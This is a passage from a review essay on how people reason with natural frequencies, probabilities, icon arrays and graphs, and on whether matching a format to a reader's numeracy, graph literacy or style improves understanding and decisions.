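On average, only 24% of people solve the problem when it is presented in natural frequencies, which is surprising if that format makes it so much easier. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, examined the written calculations of 180 students, most of whom were training to teach mathematics, to find out why.

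One problem concerned a population of 100,000 people, 10 of whom are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, as do 190 of the others, so 10 of the 200 people with needle marks, or 5%, are addicted. But many students turned the counts back into percentages and then tried to use Bayes' theorem. Across this and a similar problem about drunk drivers, students did this in 49% of the problems that gave frequencies. They converted probabilities to frequencies in only 18% of the problems that gave probabilities.

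| Numbers in the problem | Numbers in the student's calculation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Frequencies | 61% |
| Probabilities | Frequencies | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |
| Frequencies | Probabilities | 9% |

The format students calculated in mattered much more than the format they had read. From these figures, about seven in ten of the wrong answers to frequency problems came from students who had switched to probabilities. The earlier idea that people use numbers in the form they find them is only partly right, because these students switched formats about half the time.

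Weber and colleagues think the cause is schooling. German schools teach pupils to solve such problems with probabilities, and people often keep using a method they have practised even when an easier one is available. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. In the classic experiment, people learned a complicated way to measure out water with three jars. Most kept using it even when a simple way would have worked, and many failed on a problem that only the simple way could solve.

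There is some evidence that the students who chose to use frequencies were not just better at mathematics. The 42 students on the most demanding teaching course got 50% of the problems right, compared with 21% for the others, but they used frequencies about as often (32% and 35%). The figure of 49% may not apply to ordinary frequency problems, because Weber and colleagues deliberately asked for a "proportion", which can be a percentage or a count. Most experiments ask "how many out of how many", which encourages people to stay with counts.

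Even students who stayed with frequencies failed 39% of the time. One reason may be that frequencies can still leave a lot of work. Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, gave 234 students counts from the same 1,000 women but varied which counts they saw. In the easiest version, students read that 100 women tested positive and that 92 of these did not have cancer, which leaves 8. In the hardest, they read only about negative tests:

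- 10 women have cancer, and 2 of them test negative.
- 990 women don't have cancer, and 898 of them test negative.

Students now had to work out that 8 women with cancer and 92 without it test positive, add these to get 100, and then answer 8 out of 100. When the question also asked for a count, 55% got the easiest version right, compared with 21% and 23% for the two intermediate versions and 10% for the hardest. Hospitals that give patients natural frequencies therefore have to choose the right ones.

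Some people may lack the skill to use counts at all. Chapman and Liu (2009) found in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* that counts mainly helped students with high numeracy. People also have little sense of how much the format helps them. Participants in *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* rated natural frequencies as only slightly more useful than percentages, although they did consistently better with natural frequencies.

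### Counted cases or visible groups

Psychologists agree that natural frequencies shorten the calculation but disagree about whether counts are special. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that they are, because people evolved encountering events one at a time and never saw a percentage. They imagined an old doctor in a society without writing who remembers seeing a certain symptom in 8 ill people and 95 healthy people. When another person arrives with the symptom, the doctor can judge the risk from those two counts alone. Psychologists call this the *ecological rationality* account.

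According to the rival *nested sets* account, natural frequencies help because they show readers which groups are part of others. For example, the 80 women with cancer and a positive test are among both the 100 with cancer and the 1,030 with a positive test. If this account is right, percentages should work just as well when the groups are equally easy to see.

Some well-known results fit both accounts. Ayal and Beyth-Marom describe an experiment by Lewis and Keren (1999) in which 30% of people solved the problem with natural frequencies, but only 4% solved it with counts that did not all come from one group, like the 800 and the 96 above. This shows that counts alone are not enough. The result fits Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's account because they had claimed an advantage only for counts from a single group. It also fits the other account because such counts make the nested groups visible.

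To separate the accounts, researchers would have to make the groups equally clear in both formats, keep the number of steps and the form of the question the same, and change only whether the numbers are counts or chances. If the mind is specially suited to counts, people should still do better with counts.

Ayal and Beyth-Marom came close to this with 166 students and a one-step problem about insurance fraud. When the question was in the same format as the data, 37% answered correctly with counts and 33% with percentages, so counts had almost no advantage. When the formats didn't match, accuracy fell to 20% and 10%. However, students could find the answer by subtracting 75% from 100%, or 150 people from 200, which hardly tests whether people have a special ability to combine counts.

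Fenwick and colleagues describe stronger evidence from a training experiment. Students learned to solve these problems with diagrams, some in terms of frequencies and others in terms of chances. Both groups improved greatly, and the results favoured there being no difference between the two wordings. In other experiments, more lifelike icons in a picture did not help either, though they might be expected to if the mind is suited to counting real objects.

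The nested sets account also has problems. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people reasoned better when they could move cards around, whether the problems used probabilities or frequencies. Neither making every group explicit in the pack of cards nor having cases to count fully explained the improvement.

In *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer proposed another way to separate the accounts. If people process natural frequencies automatically, careful thinkers should have little advantage, but if people have to analyse the groups, careful thinkers should do better. Fenwick and colleagues report that working memory and a tendency to reflect predict success with natural frequencies. Supporters of the ecological account reply that people with these abilities are simply better at turning a written problem into cases they can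 count. That explanation makes the result compatible with both accounts, so the test no longer separates them.

Frequencies also lose their advantage when the question changes. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect*, studied questions such as how many of all the women both have cancer and test positive. In two earlier studies they cite, 96% and 78% of people answered correctly from a two-by-two table of probabilities, compared with 79% and 52% from a table of frequencies. The probability table gives the answer in one cell, while readers of the frequency table have to combine a cell with the total. In the 2024 experiment, people also seemed to do better with probabilities in such a table, but better with frequencies in a more elaborate tree diagram.

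The shorter calculation and the visible groups explain more of the results than a special ability to reason with counts does. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage derived their predictions from how much work each version required, so the predictions don't depend on the evolutionary explanation.

### Skill with either format

Fenwick and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too much attention to which format works best and too little to how people become good at these problems. They think natural frequencies help beginners find a suitable method, while people with more knowledge can choose among several methods and succeed with either format.

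In one training study, South Korean medical students learned either to draw frequency trees or to use the formula, and about 86% of answers were correct after both kinds of training. Students new to the subject gained more from frequencies, while those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it. In another study, advanced medical students solved 73% of problems with probabilities and 80% with frequencies, using diagrams that showed every relevant number. They therefore had little to calculate and mainly had to recognise which number answered the question.

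Skill with the formula is also easier to lose. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment in which about 60% of answers were correct just after training in Bayes' theorem, but only about 20% five weeks later. People who had learned to use frequencies remained highly accurate. When researchers offered a reward, those trained in the theorem stayed at about 70%, partly because some of them had revised. In a study of medical students, 47% of those who had learned to use frequencies gave correct answers two months after a one-hour class, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula.

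The evidence on real experts is weaker. Fenwick and colleagues claim that mathematically trained people do very well with difficult probability problems, but they rely on their own study, which they had not yet published. They present the comparison of experts with beginners mainly as a plan for research. Even if they are right, a hospital can't assume that the patients who read its leaflets have had this training.

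### Whether better inference changes decisions

A more accurate probability doesn't necessarily lead to a different choice. Suppose doctors order a further test for anyone whose chance of cancer is above 3%. A doctor who thinks a positive mammogram means a 75% chance will order the test, and so will one who correctly puts it at 7.8%. The mistake would matter if the choice were whether to start treatment straight away.

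*Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial that measured both inference and choice in 874 doctors, most of whom worked in the UK. The doctors read about a patient who had a 50% chance of having "Green syndrome", an invented disease, and then tested positive on a blood test. The test detects 60% of cases and is correctly negative for 90% of people without the disease. Among 1,000 patients with a 50% chance of disease before the test, 300 of the 500 with the disease would test positive, and so would 50 of the 500 without it. The chance of disease after a positive test is therefore 300 out of 350, or 86%.

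All the doctors received a short text about the test's accuracy. Three of the four groups also received a display: a frequency tree, a graph for reading off the new probability, or a nomogram, on which they had to draw a line through three scales.

| Format | Correct probability | Would treat | Would order a brain biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11.8% | 55.7% | 31.0% |
| Text and nomogram | 25.8% | 57.7% | 28.9% |
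| Text and graph | 39.9% | 65.1% | 26.2% |
| Text and frequency tree | 35.3% | 64.3% | 26.6% |

The tree tripled the share of doctors who found the right probability, but the graph, which contained no counts, did at least as well. Even with the tree, most doctors got the probability wrong. When asked how many of the patients with a positive test had the disease, 84% of them correctly answered 300. Many must therefore have made a mistake when they turned this number into a probability.

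The effect on treatment was much smaller. Compared with text alone, the graph and the tree each raised the share of doctors who would treat by about 9 percentage points, although the result for the tree was barely compatible with no effect.

Ben-Shlomo and colleagues concluded that the displays changed treatment by changing the doctors' estimates. This explanation fits the results for the graph better than those for the tree. With the graph, the odds of choosing treatment were 1.49 times those with text alone, and this ratio fell to 0.99 once the researchers adjusted for each doctor's estimate. With the tree, it fell only from 1.43 to 1.28. Both adjusted ratios are very uncertain, but the tree may also have made treatment more attractive in some other way, perhaps because 300 looks so much larger than 50.

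The trial also can't show that the doctors with displays decided better, because, as Ben-Shlomo and colleagues accepted, there was no correct choice. Treatment prevented serious disability but cost £30,000 and often had side effects, while a biopsy would make the diagnosis nearly certain but carried some risk to the patient. They expect more accurate diagnosis to improve treatment decisions, which is reasonable, but testing this would have required a case in which the right probability made one option clearly better.

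## Experiments on whether the best format depends on the reader's skills

Many experiments show that a format helps some readers more than others. But giving people different formats would be justified only by a crossover interaction, which means that different groups do better with different formats.

### What matching can gain

Suppose w(g) is the share of readers in group g, and A(f, g) is that group's average score with format f. The most that matching formats to groups can add to the overall average is

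```
gain  =  Σg w(g) × [ max over f of A(f, g) ]  −  max over f of [ Σg w(g) × A(f, g) ]
```

The gain from matching the format to the reader's skills is the average score when each group gets its own best format, minus the average score when everyone gets the format that is best overall. The gain is zero if the same format is best for every group.

Even when there is a real crossover, matching the format to the reader may improve scores only slightly. In the invented example from the first section, icons raise the weaker readers' score from 40% to 70% but lower the stronger readers' score from 80% to 75%. If the two groups are the same size, giving everyone icons produces an average of 72.5%, while giving icons only to the weaker readers produces 75%. Getting the extra 2.5 points would require identifying the weaker readers, and every sorting mistake would reduce the gain.

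Crossovers are also harder to detect than average differences, because researchers have to compare the format's effect in one group with its effect in another. With groups of equal size, the margin of error for this comparison is twice as large as for the format's average effect. Detecting a difference between the groups' effects that is as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many people. Hawley (2008) noted that virtually no studies of numerical formats had enough people of low and high numeracy to show whether the best format differed between them.

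### Numeracy and natural frequencies

Chapman and Liu tested whether natural frequencies help numerate people more than less numerate people. Each of 346 students solved one problem with probabilities and another with natural frequencies. The medical problem was about a prenatal test for Down's syndrome. Out of 10,000 babies, 100 have the condition, and 90 of these test positive, as do 99 of the others, so the chance that a baby who tests positive has the condition is 90 out of 189. The car problem was about 10,000 trips, of which 100 end in an accident. The driver is drunk on 55 of those 100 trips and on 500 of the others, so the chance of an accident when the driver is drunk is 55 out of 555.

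The students also took an 11-question numeracy test, and Chapman and Liu split them near the middle score into 190 more numerate and 156 less numerate students. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Problem | Format | More numerate | Less numerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Probabilities | 1% | 0% |
| Medical | Natural frequencies | 27% | 7% |
| Car | Probabilities | 7% | 1% |
| Car | Natural frequencies | 31% | 10% |

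Some students who saw counts answered "90 out of 10,000" or "55 out of 10,000". They had found the right cases but compared them with the whole population instead of with everyone who tested positive or every trip with a drunk driver. With counts, they didn't have to multiply, but they still had to know which numbers belonged in the answer.

In the car problem, natural frequencies raised the score of the more numerate students by 24 percentage points and that of the less numerate by 9. But the less numerate improved more when measured by the *odds* of a correct answer, which are the share of students who get it right divided by the share who get it wrong. Their odds rose by a factor of 11, from 1/99 to 10/90, while the odds for the more numerate rose by a factor of about 6, from 7/93 to 31/69. Both scales are valid. A teacher who wants to know how many more students will succeed needs percentage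 points, while many statistical models use odds because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100.

However, the figure of 11 is unreliable because it depends on very few correct answers. Only about 78 of the less numerate students saw each version of each problem, so "1%" is a single student. If one more had answered correctly, the odds would have risen by a factor of only about 4, which is less than for the more numerate students. In the medical problem, the ratio can't be calculated for the less numerate students because none of them solved the version with probabilities.

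In their own analysis, Chapman and Liu used odds, combined both problems and kept each student's full numeracy score instead of splitting the group in two. They found a significant interaction (P = 0.0003), with the format mattering more to students with higher scores, so their conclusion doesn't depend on using percentage points. The size of the interaction is less clear, because the article reports an estimate of 0.05 but a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.03, and the interval should contain the estimate.

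None of this matters much for choosing a format. Natural frequencies were better for both groups in both problems, so everyone should get them. Chapman and Liu concluded that people with different levels of numeracy need different help with decisions. That may be right about teaching people or doing the calculation for them, but their results give no reason to show anyone probabilities instead.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. As Chapman and Liu describe it, Bramwell, West and Salmon (2006) gave the medical problem to obstetricians, midwives, pregnant women and the women's companions. Natural frequencies helped only the obstetricians, and the other three groups did equally badly with both formats.

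### When the less numerate gain more

In other experiments, people with low numeracy benefited most from an easier format. Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2006) ran three experiments in which 303 adults of working age chose between hospitals and answered questions about them. One comparison gave staffing as either patients per nurse or nurses per 100 patients. A hospital with 5 patients per nurse has 20 nurses per 100 patients, and one with 4 has 25. Both formats give the same information, but the better hospital has the larger number only in the second, and most people expect larger numbers to be better.

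According to Chapman and Liu, less numerate participants understood more and chose more accurately when a higher number was better, while the format made little difference to the more numerate. Peters and colleagues, who reported on all three experiments in 2007, summed up their advice as "less is more". The less numerate made better choices when the format required less mental work and drew attention to what the important figures meant.

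Peters and colleagues also found in 2006 that less numerate people rated a risk of "10 out of 100" as larger than a risk of "10%", while more numerate people rated the two the same. This difference is somewhat expected, because several questions on the usual numeracy tests involve converting percentages into counts. Peters's broader explanation, in *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk*, is that more numerate people pay more attention to numbers and translate them into something meaningful, while the decisions of less numerate people depend more on emotions, mood and trust.

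Chapman and Liu reconciled their results with these by distinguishing between understanding a number and calculating with it. Anyone who understands a staffing ratio can immediately see which hospital is better. In the Down's syndrome problem, a reader who understands every number still has to combine them. An easier format may therefore remove the only obstacle in the hospital task but just one of several in the Down's syndrome problem.

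Suppose people solve a problem only if their numeracy score reaches a certain level, and a better format lowers that level. Lowering it from 7 to 3 in the hospital task would help people who score between 3 and 6. Lowering it in the medical problem from 12, which nobody can reach on an 11-question test, to 9 would help only people who score 9 or more. The new format would then help less numerate people in the first task and more numerate people in the second, without harming anyone in either.

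The difference between understanding and calculating can't be the whole explanation, though. Mandel and Navarrete (2015), in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, describe two experiments in which less skilled people gained more on Bayesian problems, which require calculation. Grids showing natural frequencies helped medical patients with low numeracy more than other patients, and natural frequencies helped inexperienced business students more than experienced managers. The hurdle picture can fit these results if the problems or displays were easier than Chapman and Liu's. But it can fit almost any pattern of unequal gains unless researchers estimate the hurdle's height beforehand.

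### Icon arrays for comparing groups of different sizes

Icon arrays can help people avoid *denominator neglect*, the mistake of comparing numbers of cases without considering the sizes of the groups. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) describes an experiment involving an invented heart drug. Of 800 patients who didn't take the drug, 80 died of a heart attack, compared with 5 of the 100 who did. The drug halves the risk, from 10% to 5%. Someone who compares only the 80 deaths with the 5 will think it cuts the risk by 94%.

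The participants were 1,047 people from national samples in the United States and Germany, and half of them also saw icon arrays with one circle for each patient. When the groups of patients differed in size, the icons reduced the share of wrong answers from 74% to 42% among less numerate people and from 26% to 15% among more numerate people. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues concluded that icons are particularly effective for the less numerate. This is true in percentage points, since errors fell by 32 points among the less numerate and 11 among the more numerate, but the icons eliminated about the same proportion of errors in both groups (43% and 42%).

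Okan and colleagues did a similar experiment with 168 people, this time dividing them by graph literacy. The shares of correct answers were:

| Graph literacy | Numbers only | Numbers and icons |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 48% | 64% |
| Higher | 51% | 87% |

Here the more graph-literate people benefited more from icons on either scale. They gained 36 points, compared with 16 for the others, and their odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 6.4, compared with 1.9. But both groups did better with icons, so this also supports giving icons to everybody.

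Neither experiment was a good test for a crossover, because both added icons to the numbers instead of replacing them. People who found the icons confusing could ignore them and use the numbers.

Garcia-Retamero and colleagues describe the same effect with language skills. In an experiment with 96 Polish immigrants to the United Kingdom, icons improved accuracy more when the text was in English than when it was in Polish. They suggest that people reading English relied on the icons instead of the text.

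### Graph literacy and a reported crossover

*Numbers Can Be Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Gaissmaier, Wegwarth and colleagues, 2012) reported that people with low graph literacy do better with numbers and people with high graph literacy do better with graphics. The researchers gave 275 people in Germany information about painkillers or the risks of smoking. Some saw only numbers, such as "4 out of 10", and others saw one of several graphics that ranged from simple shapes to photographs. People could work out the exact numbers by counting the units in the graphics.

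Participants answered questions about the overall message, such as which drug had the fewest side effects, and about exact figures. They answered first with the information in front of them, then from memory about half an hour later, and again after two weeks. The realism of the graphics made no difference, but the effect of graphics compared with numbers depended on graph literacy (P = 0.04).

This pattern fits a crossover, but the evidence is weak. The main analysis included the 215 people who took part all three times, and the published statistics imply that only 30 of them had seen numbers. Among those 30, people with low graph literacy did better than people with high graph literacy, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07). The result was also odd, because in the sample as a whole, people who were better with graphs also tended to be better with numbers.

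The group with "low" graph literacy also scored low only by comparison. Its members answered an average of 75% of the questions on the graph-literacy test correctly, slightly above the 72% average in a representative German sample. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who struggle with graphs.

Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023), in *The Lure of Beauty*, repeated the comparison with 160 students in Spain and the same information about painkillers. Half of the students received numbers or a graphic at random, and the other half chose for themselves. The average scores, which combine understanding and memory, were:

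| Graph literacy | Numbers | Graphic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| Higher | 70.3% | 77.4% |

The format with the higher average score depended on students' graph literacy, and this interaction was much clearer than before (P < 0.001). After adjustment for numeracy and other differences, students with lower graph literacy scored about 12 points higher with numbers than with the graphic, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Students with higher graph literacy scored about 4 points higher with the graphic, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (P = 0.18). Based on the published averages, only about 20 of the highly graph-literate students appear to have seen the graphic.

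The replication makes it harder to dismiss the first result as chance, particularly because students with lower graph literacy again did better with numbers than students with higher graph literacy did, but it doesn't explain why. More numerate students also scored slightly lower overall, which is hard to believe when the test was about numbers. Gaissmaier and colleagues suggest that the numeracy test was too easy to separate the better students, and they accept that their graphic may have been harder to understand than others. Because the two experiments used similar materials, the crossover may be specific to these displays. Letting half of the students choose their format also weakens the comparison, since those who chose the graphic may have differed in other ways from those who chose numbers.

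If the crossover is real, matching the format to each reader's graph literacy would raise the average score by about 2 points compared with giving everyone numbers. About three in ten of the Spanish students counted as highly graph-literate, and they scored 7.1 points higher with the graphic (0.3 × 7.1 ≈ 2). With the adjusted estimate of about 4 points, the overall gain would be about 1 point. Matching would also require giving every reader a graph-literacy test that takes about nine minutes. The gain would be in knowledge, and neither experiment measured whether people made better choices.

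### Choosing between six medicines

In *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?*, Tiede and Gaissmaier (2023) asked 665 people in the United States to imagine that they had multiple sclerosis and to choose one of six invented medicines. Participants could see how many people out of 100 benefited from each medicine and how many had side effects, as numbers, icon arrays or a mixture of the two.

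Two of the six medicines each helped 67 people, but one caused side effects in 31 people and the other in 37, so the second was plainly worse. Four of the medicines were worse than another in this way, and the researchers counted either of the remaining two as a correct choice.

On average, people chose about equally well with numbers and with icons. But with numbers, each extra point on a seven-question numeracy test nearly doubled the odds of a correct choice, while with icons numeracy made almost no difference.

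If the formats are equally good on average, and numeracy helps with only one of them, the less numerate should do better with icons and the more numerate with numbers. Tiede and Gaissmaier didn't set out to test for this crossover, but their estimates imply it. For people with average graph literacy and no time limit, the difference between the formats is

log odds with icons − log odds with numbers = −0.13 − 0.64 × (numeracy score − 3.6)

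where 3.6 is the average numeracy score. The difference is zero at a score of about 3.4. Someone who scores 2 has odds of a correct choice about 2.4 times as high with icons, and someone who scores 5 has odds about 2.8 times as high with numbers.

This would be a sizeable crossover in decisions, but it is a prediction from a statistical model that assumes numeracy has a steady effect along the whole scale. The average difference between the formats is so uncertain that the true crossover could be at almost any score between 1 and 5. To confirm it, researchers would have to show separately that less numerate people choose better with icons and that more numerate people choose better with numbers. Tiede and Gaissmaier also do not report the same interaction for their eight factual questions, on which people did worse with icons overall.

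They also found no sign that graph literacy changed which format was better for choosing. This counts only slightly against the 2012 and 2023 results, because they measured graph literacy with just four questions, and the answers were not very consistent with one another.

When three of the medicines were shown with numbers and three with icons, people made worse choices than with either format alone, and they tended to favour the medicines shown with icons. So even when formats are matched to readers, each reader should see all the options in the same format.

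Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau (2020), in *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency*, also expected numeracy to matter less with a graph. They asked 127 people whether various fertilizers made a plant more likely to bloom. In a problem of this kind, 210 of 300 treated plants might bloom, compared with 120 of 150 untreated ones. The fertilizer made blooming slightly less likely, since 70% of the treated plants bloomed and 80% of the untreated ones did, but someone who compared only 210 with 120 might think it worked.

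People rated each fertilizer from −10 to +10, and the correct rating was always −1. For the hardest problem, the average rating was −0.61 with a stacked bar graph and +0.98 with a table, so the graph brought the average closer to the correct rating. Individual ratings varied by several points in both groups, so many people were far off. But numeracy mattered about as much with the graph as with the table. The participants were not well suited to testing the prediction, because 45% of them got every question on the numeracy test right.

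### Knowledge of accounting

Knowledge of a subject might also change which format is best. Accountants learn from tables of figures, so they may see a trend in a table that a beginner could see only in a graph. Strong and Portz tested this idea with 87 students in *A Further Investigation Of Tables Versus Graphs For Decision-Making*. The students looked at five years of financial data for each of 20 firms and predicted which would go bankrupt. Half the firms had gone bankrupt, so guessing would give about 10 correct predictions.

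| Accounting courses taken | Correct with tables | Correct with graphs |
|---|---|---|
| At least 12 credit hours | 14.05 | 14.35 |
| No more than 6 credit hours | 13.43 | 14.71 |

Both groups did at least as well with graphs as with tables, so there was no crossover. Graphs were better on average in the overall analysis, and Strong and Portz report no significant interaction between format and knowledge. They concluded that knowledge affects how people use the formats because the difference between tables and graphs was significant only for students with little accounting knowledge. But an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without differing reliably between them.

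The groups may not have differed much in relevant knowledge either. They scored almost the same, 4.80 and 4.69, on eight questions about interpreting financial ratios, the skill the task required. Vessey and Galletta's experiment with MBA students had a similar problem.

### Charts that rank differently for different people

All these experiments measure a skill and then check whether it predicts the best format. Researchers can also test each person many times with every format and see directly whether the ranking of formats changes from person to person. Davis, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks of Ranking*, did this with 109 people, who each made 1,200 judgments. Each chart showed five values, two of them marked, and people had to say what percentage the smaller marked value was of the larger. If the two values were 40 and 50, the answer would be 80%.

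People were most accurate on average with an ordinary bar chart, but an estimated 20% to 25% of them were consistently more accurate with a pie chart, a bubble chart or a stacked bar chart. Fewer than 40% shared the usual ranking, in which bars come first and pies second. Accuracy also varied more between people, typically by 1.5 to 3 percentage points, than it did between pie, bubble and stacked bar charts, where the difference was typically 1 to 1.5 points.

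This is the strongest evidence that the best format can depend on the person, because a few lucky guesses are unlikely to produce a consistent advantage over so many trials. However, the trials tested reading accuracy, not decisions. Someone who reads 80% as 78% will usually make the same choice as someone who reads it correctly. The error matters only when two options are close, or when people have to add up many readings.

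The experiment also doesn't offer a quick way to find the people who should get a different chart. Davis and colleagues say the nature and origin of the individual differences are unknown. People who were accurate with one chart tended to be accurate with the others, so a test of general chart-reading skill would mostly show who reads charts well, not which chart each person reads best.

The best format may depend on spatial ability, which includes skills such as imagining how a shape looks after it is turned. Davis and colleagues cite experiments by Micallef and colleagues and by Ottley and colleagues in which spatial ability affected how well people solved Bayesian problems with visualizations. But people with good spatial skills may do better with every picture, which would not mean that the best format depends on skill.

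*The State of the Art in Visualization Literacy* (Varona, Bonilla and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 374 papers and found that most tests of people's skill with charts focus on reading them and neglect other skills, such as judging charts critically or connecting them to other knowledge.

Ambati, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Do Visualization Literacy Assessment Tests Account for High-Level Visualization Comprehension?*, examined whether a standard 12-question visualization literacy test predicts what people take away from a chart when nobody asks them a specific question. Eighty people each described 16 charts from news sites, government agencies and other sources, and the researchers judged how closely each description matched the designer's intended message. Test scores had no detectable relationship with how well the descriptions matched (P = 0.58).

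This suggests that a test that asks people to look up values may not predict whether they will get the point of a chart, let alone which kind of chart would help them most. That is a reason for caution about choosing formats by test score. Chart-reading skill may still be useful, since people may notice more than they write down, and a reader can understand a chart but find something other than the designer's message interesting.

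Designers may not have to sort readers into groups if they understand readers' needs well. *Cognitive Affordances in Visualization* (2025), which treats readers' characteristics as influences that can strengthen, weaken or remove what a chart conveys, gives the example of colour vision. Some readers cannot tell two categories apart if a chart distinguishes them only by red and green. Designers usually choose colours that everyone can distinguish, or add a second cue such as shape, and then give everyone the same chart.

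## Choosing a format by thinking style, preference or automatic adaptation

Designers can fit a format to its reader by testing numeracy or graph literacy, but they can also classify people by how they think, let them choose a format, or have software adjust the display. Someone who briefs one president can tailor the briefing by trial and error, but a hospital or a bank needs a method that works for thousands of strangers. Any such method is worth using only if people decide better with it than they would if everyone had the best single format.

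### Thinking style

*Cognitive style* is a person's usual way of taking in and organising information, as distinct from their knowledge or ability. Lusk and Kersnick (1979), in *The Effect of Cognitive Style and Report Format on Task Performance*, tested whether cognitive style matters when people use business reports. They gave 403 people the Embedded Figures Test, which involves finding a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing, and used the scores to classify them as more or less analytic. Each person ranked five reports by expected difficulty, then used one of them to answer 20 questions.

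One report gave the raw data. The other four, all derived from it, were a table of percentages, a histogram, a cumulative graph of the raw data and a cumulative graph of the percentages. A cumulative graph shows running totals, so to find how many customers spent between £40 and £50, for example, a reader has to subtract the number who spent up to £40 from the number who spent up to £50.

Both groups expected the reports to get harder in that order, and did worse with the ones they expected to be harder. The more analytic people did better with all five. The raw data suited both groups best, so there was no reason to give them different reports. The Embedded Figures Test has right and wrong answers, so it may measure ability more than style, which would explain why high scorers did better with every report. The raw data may also have had an unfair advantage, because nobody can recover exact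 figures from a histogram, or totals from percentages alone.

Huber (1983), in *Cognitive Style as a Basis for MIS and DSS Designs*, concluded that research on cognitive style did not provide a satisfactory basis for design rules, and that further research was unlikely to help. Huber advised managers to be sceptical of anyone who wanted to design a system around users' scores on a paper-and-pencil test. Robey (1983) replied in *Cognitive Style and DSS Design*, accepting this conclusion, but thought that awareness of cognitive style could still be valuable during system development.

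Robey's more modest claim is plausible. Bačić and Appan, in *Impact of Domain Knowledge on Information Presentation Format Choice*, argue that report designers often know less about the business than the managers who read the reports, and so choose formats that suit their own understanding of the problem. They don't test this, but if they are right, designers who realise that readers may think differently have a reason to ask them.

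Later researchers looked for effects of personality. Liu, Crouser and Ottley (2020), in *Survey on Individual Differences in Visualization*, reviewed 29 publications on stable traits and found mixed results. In one experiment, people searched for items in a hierarchy, such as files in nested folders. Those who scored high on neuroticism, the tendency to feel stress and other negative emotions, tended to do well when the display showed groups as nested containers. Those who scored low did better with an indented list.

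This looks like a crossover, but researchers disagree about the cause. Some suggest that more neurotic people feel more in control of a display, while others suggest that feeling out of control helps with an unfamiliar display. The results for extraversion also varied between studies. An experiment with 50 people found no relationship between extraversion and performance, a larger one found that extraverts were faster, and a third found no difference in speed but more accurate answers from introverts. All of these were search tasks, so they show little about which format would help people make better choices.

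### What research on learning styles adds

Many teachers believe that "visual learners" learn best from pictures and "auditory learners" from speech. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) pointed out that showing this requires a randomised experiment in which everyone takes the same final test and students with different styles do best with different teaching methods, a pattern called a crossover interaction.

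Pashler and colleagues found ample evidence that people have preferences and differ in their abilities, but virtually no evidence of this crossover. Few studies had used a suitable design, and several of those contradicted the theory. But they warned that many versions of the idea remained untested.

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that students learned more when the teaching matched their style. The average gain was about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to put a typical matched student ahead of about 62% of unmatched ones. An earlier review, *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, found no overall gain.

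Even if the average gain from matching is real, it doesn't show that different students need different formats. Suppose pictures raise visual learners' scores by 1 standard deviation compared with speech, and auditory learners' scores by 0.4. Matching gives visual learners pictures and auditory learners speech, so visual learners score 1 higher than they would with the mismatched format, and auditory learners score 0.4 lower. If the groups are the same size, the average gain from matching is 0.3, even though everyone would learn more from pictures.

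The result was similar in one of the 21 studies, in which 140 college students learned grammar from either narration or on-screen text. Visual learners scored 1.20 standard deviations higher with text than with narration. Auditory learners also scored 0.74 standard deviations higher with text, even though narration was meant to suit them.

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger therefore also counted how often at least two groups in the same study did better with matched teaching. This happened on 11 of 42 measures of learning (26%), and in 25% of another 12 studies that didn't report enough figures for the main analysis. The count included any difference in the right direction, however small. Both rates are close to what chance would produce. If neither style nor format had any effect, each of two groups would have an even chance of appearing to benefit, so both would appear to benefit about a quarter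 of the time.

Some of the crossovers were large, including one among 66 university students learning vocabulary, so chance may not explain them all. But Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger found that most of the studies with a crossover didn't meet the quality standards they applied, and they concluded that the benefits were too small and too rare to justify widespread use. They also warned that students who believe they have a particular style may not develop other skills.

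These studies measured learning, not decisions. Students usually have to remember material they can no longer see, whereas someone comparing two loans can keep looking at the figures. A format that makes facts easier to remember may not help someone who has them on the page.

### When liking a format predicts doing well with it

People still use learning styles to explain which formats they prefer. In *Words and numbers*, medical and journalism students said how they would like to receive information about risk, and one wrote, "I work better with visual aids as opposed to numbers".

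Preferences would be a good basis for giving people different formats if people did better with the format they preferred, whether pictures or numbers. Most studies address the easier question of whether the most popular format is also the best one on average.

In Lusk and Kersnick's experiment, people did better with the reports they expected to be easier, and the researchers suggested choosing reports on that basis. But this result comes from comparing average rankings with average scores, so it doesn't show that someone with an unusual ranking would have done better with the report they ranked easiest.

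Popularity was a worse guide to choosing a format in a randomised experiment by Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues (2021), reported in *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*. The 407 participants saw either icon arrays or a bar graph showing how many people have a major stroke or die within five years of choosing surgery, a stent or medication for a blocked artery in the neck. They answered three questions, such as which treatment had the highest chance of a major stroke, then saw both formats and chose the one they preferred.

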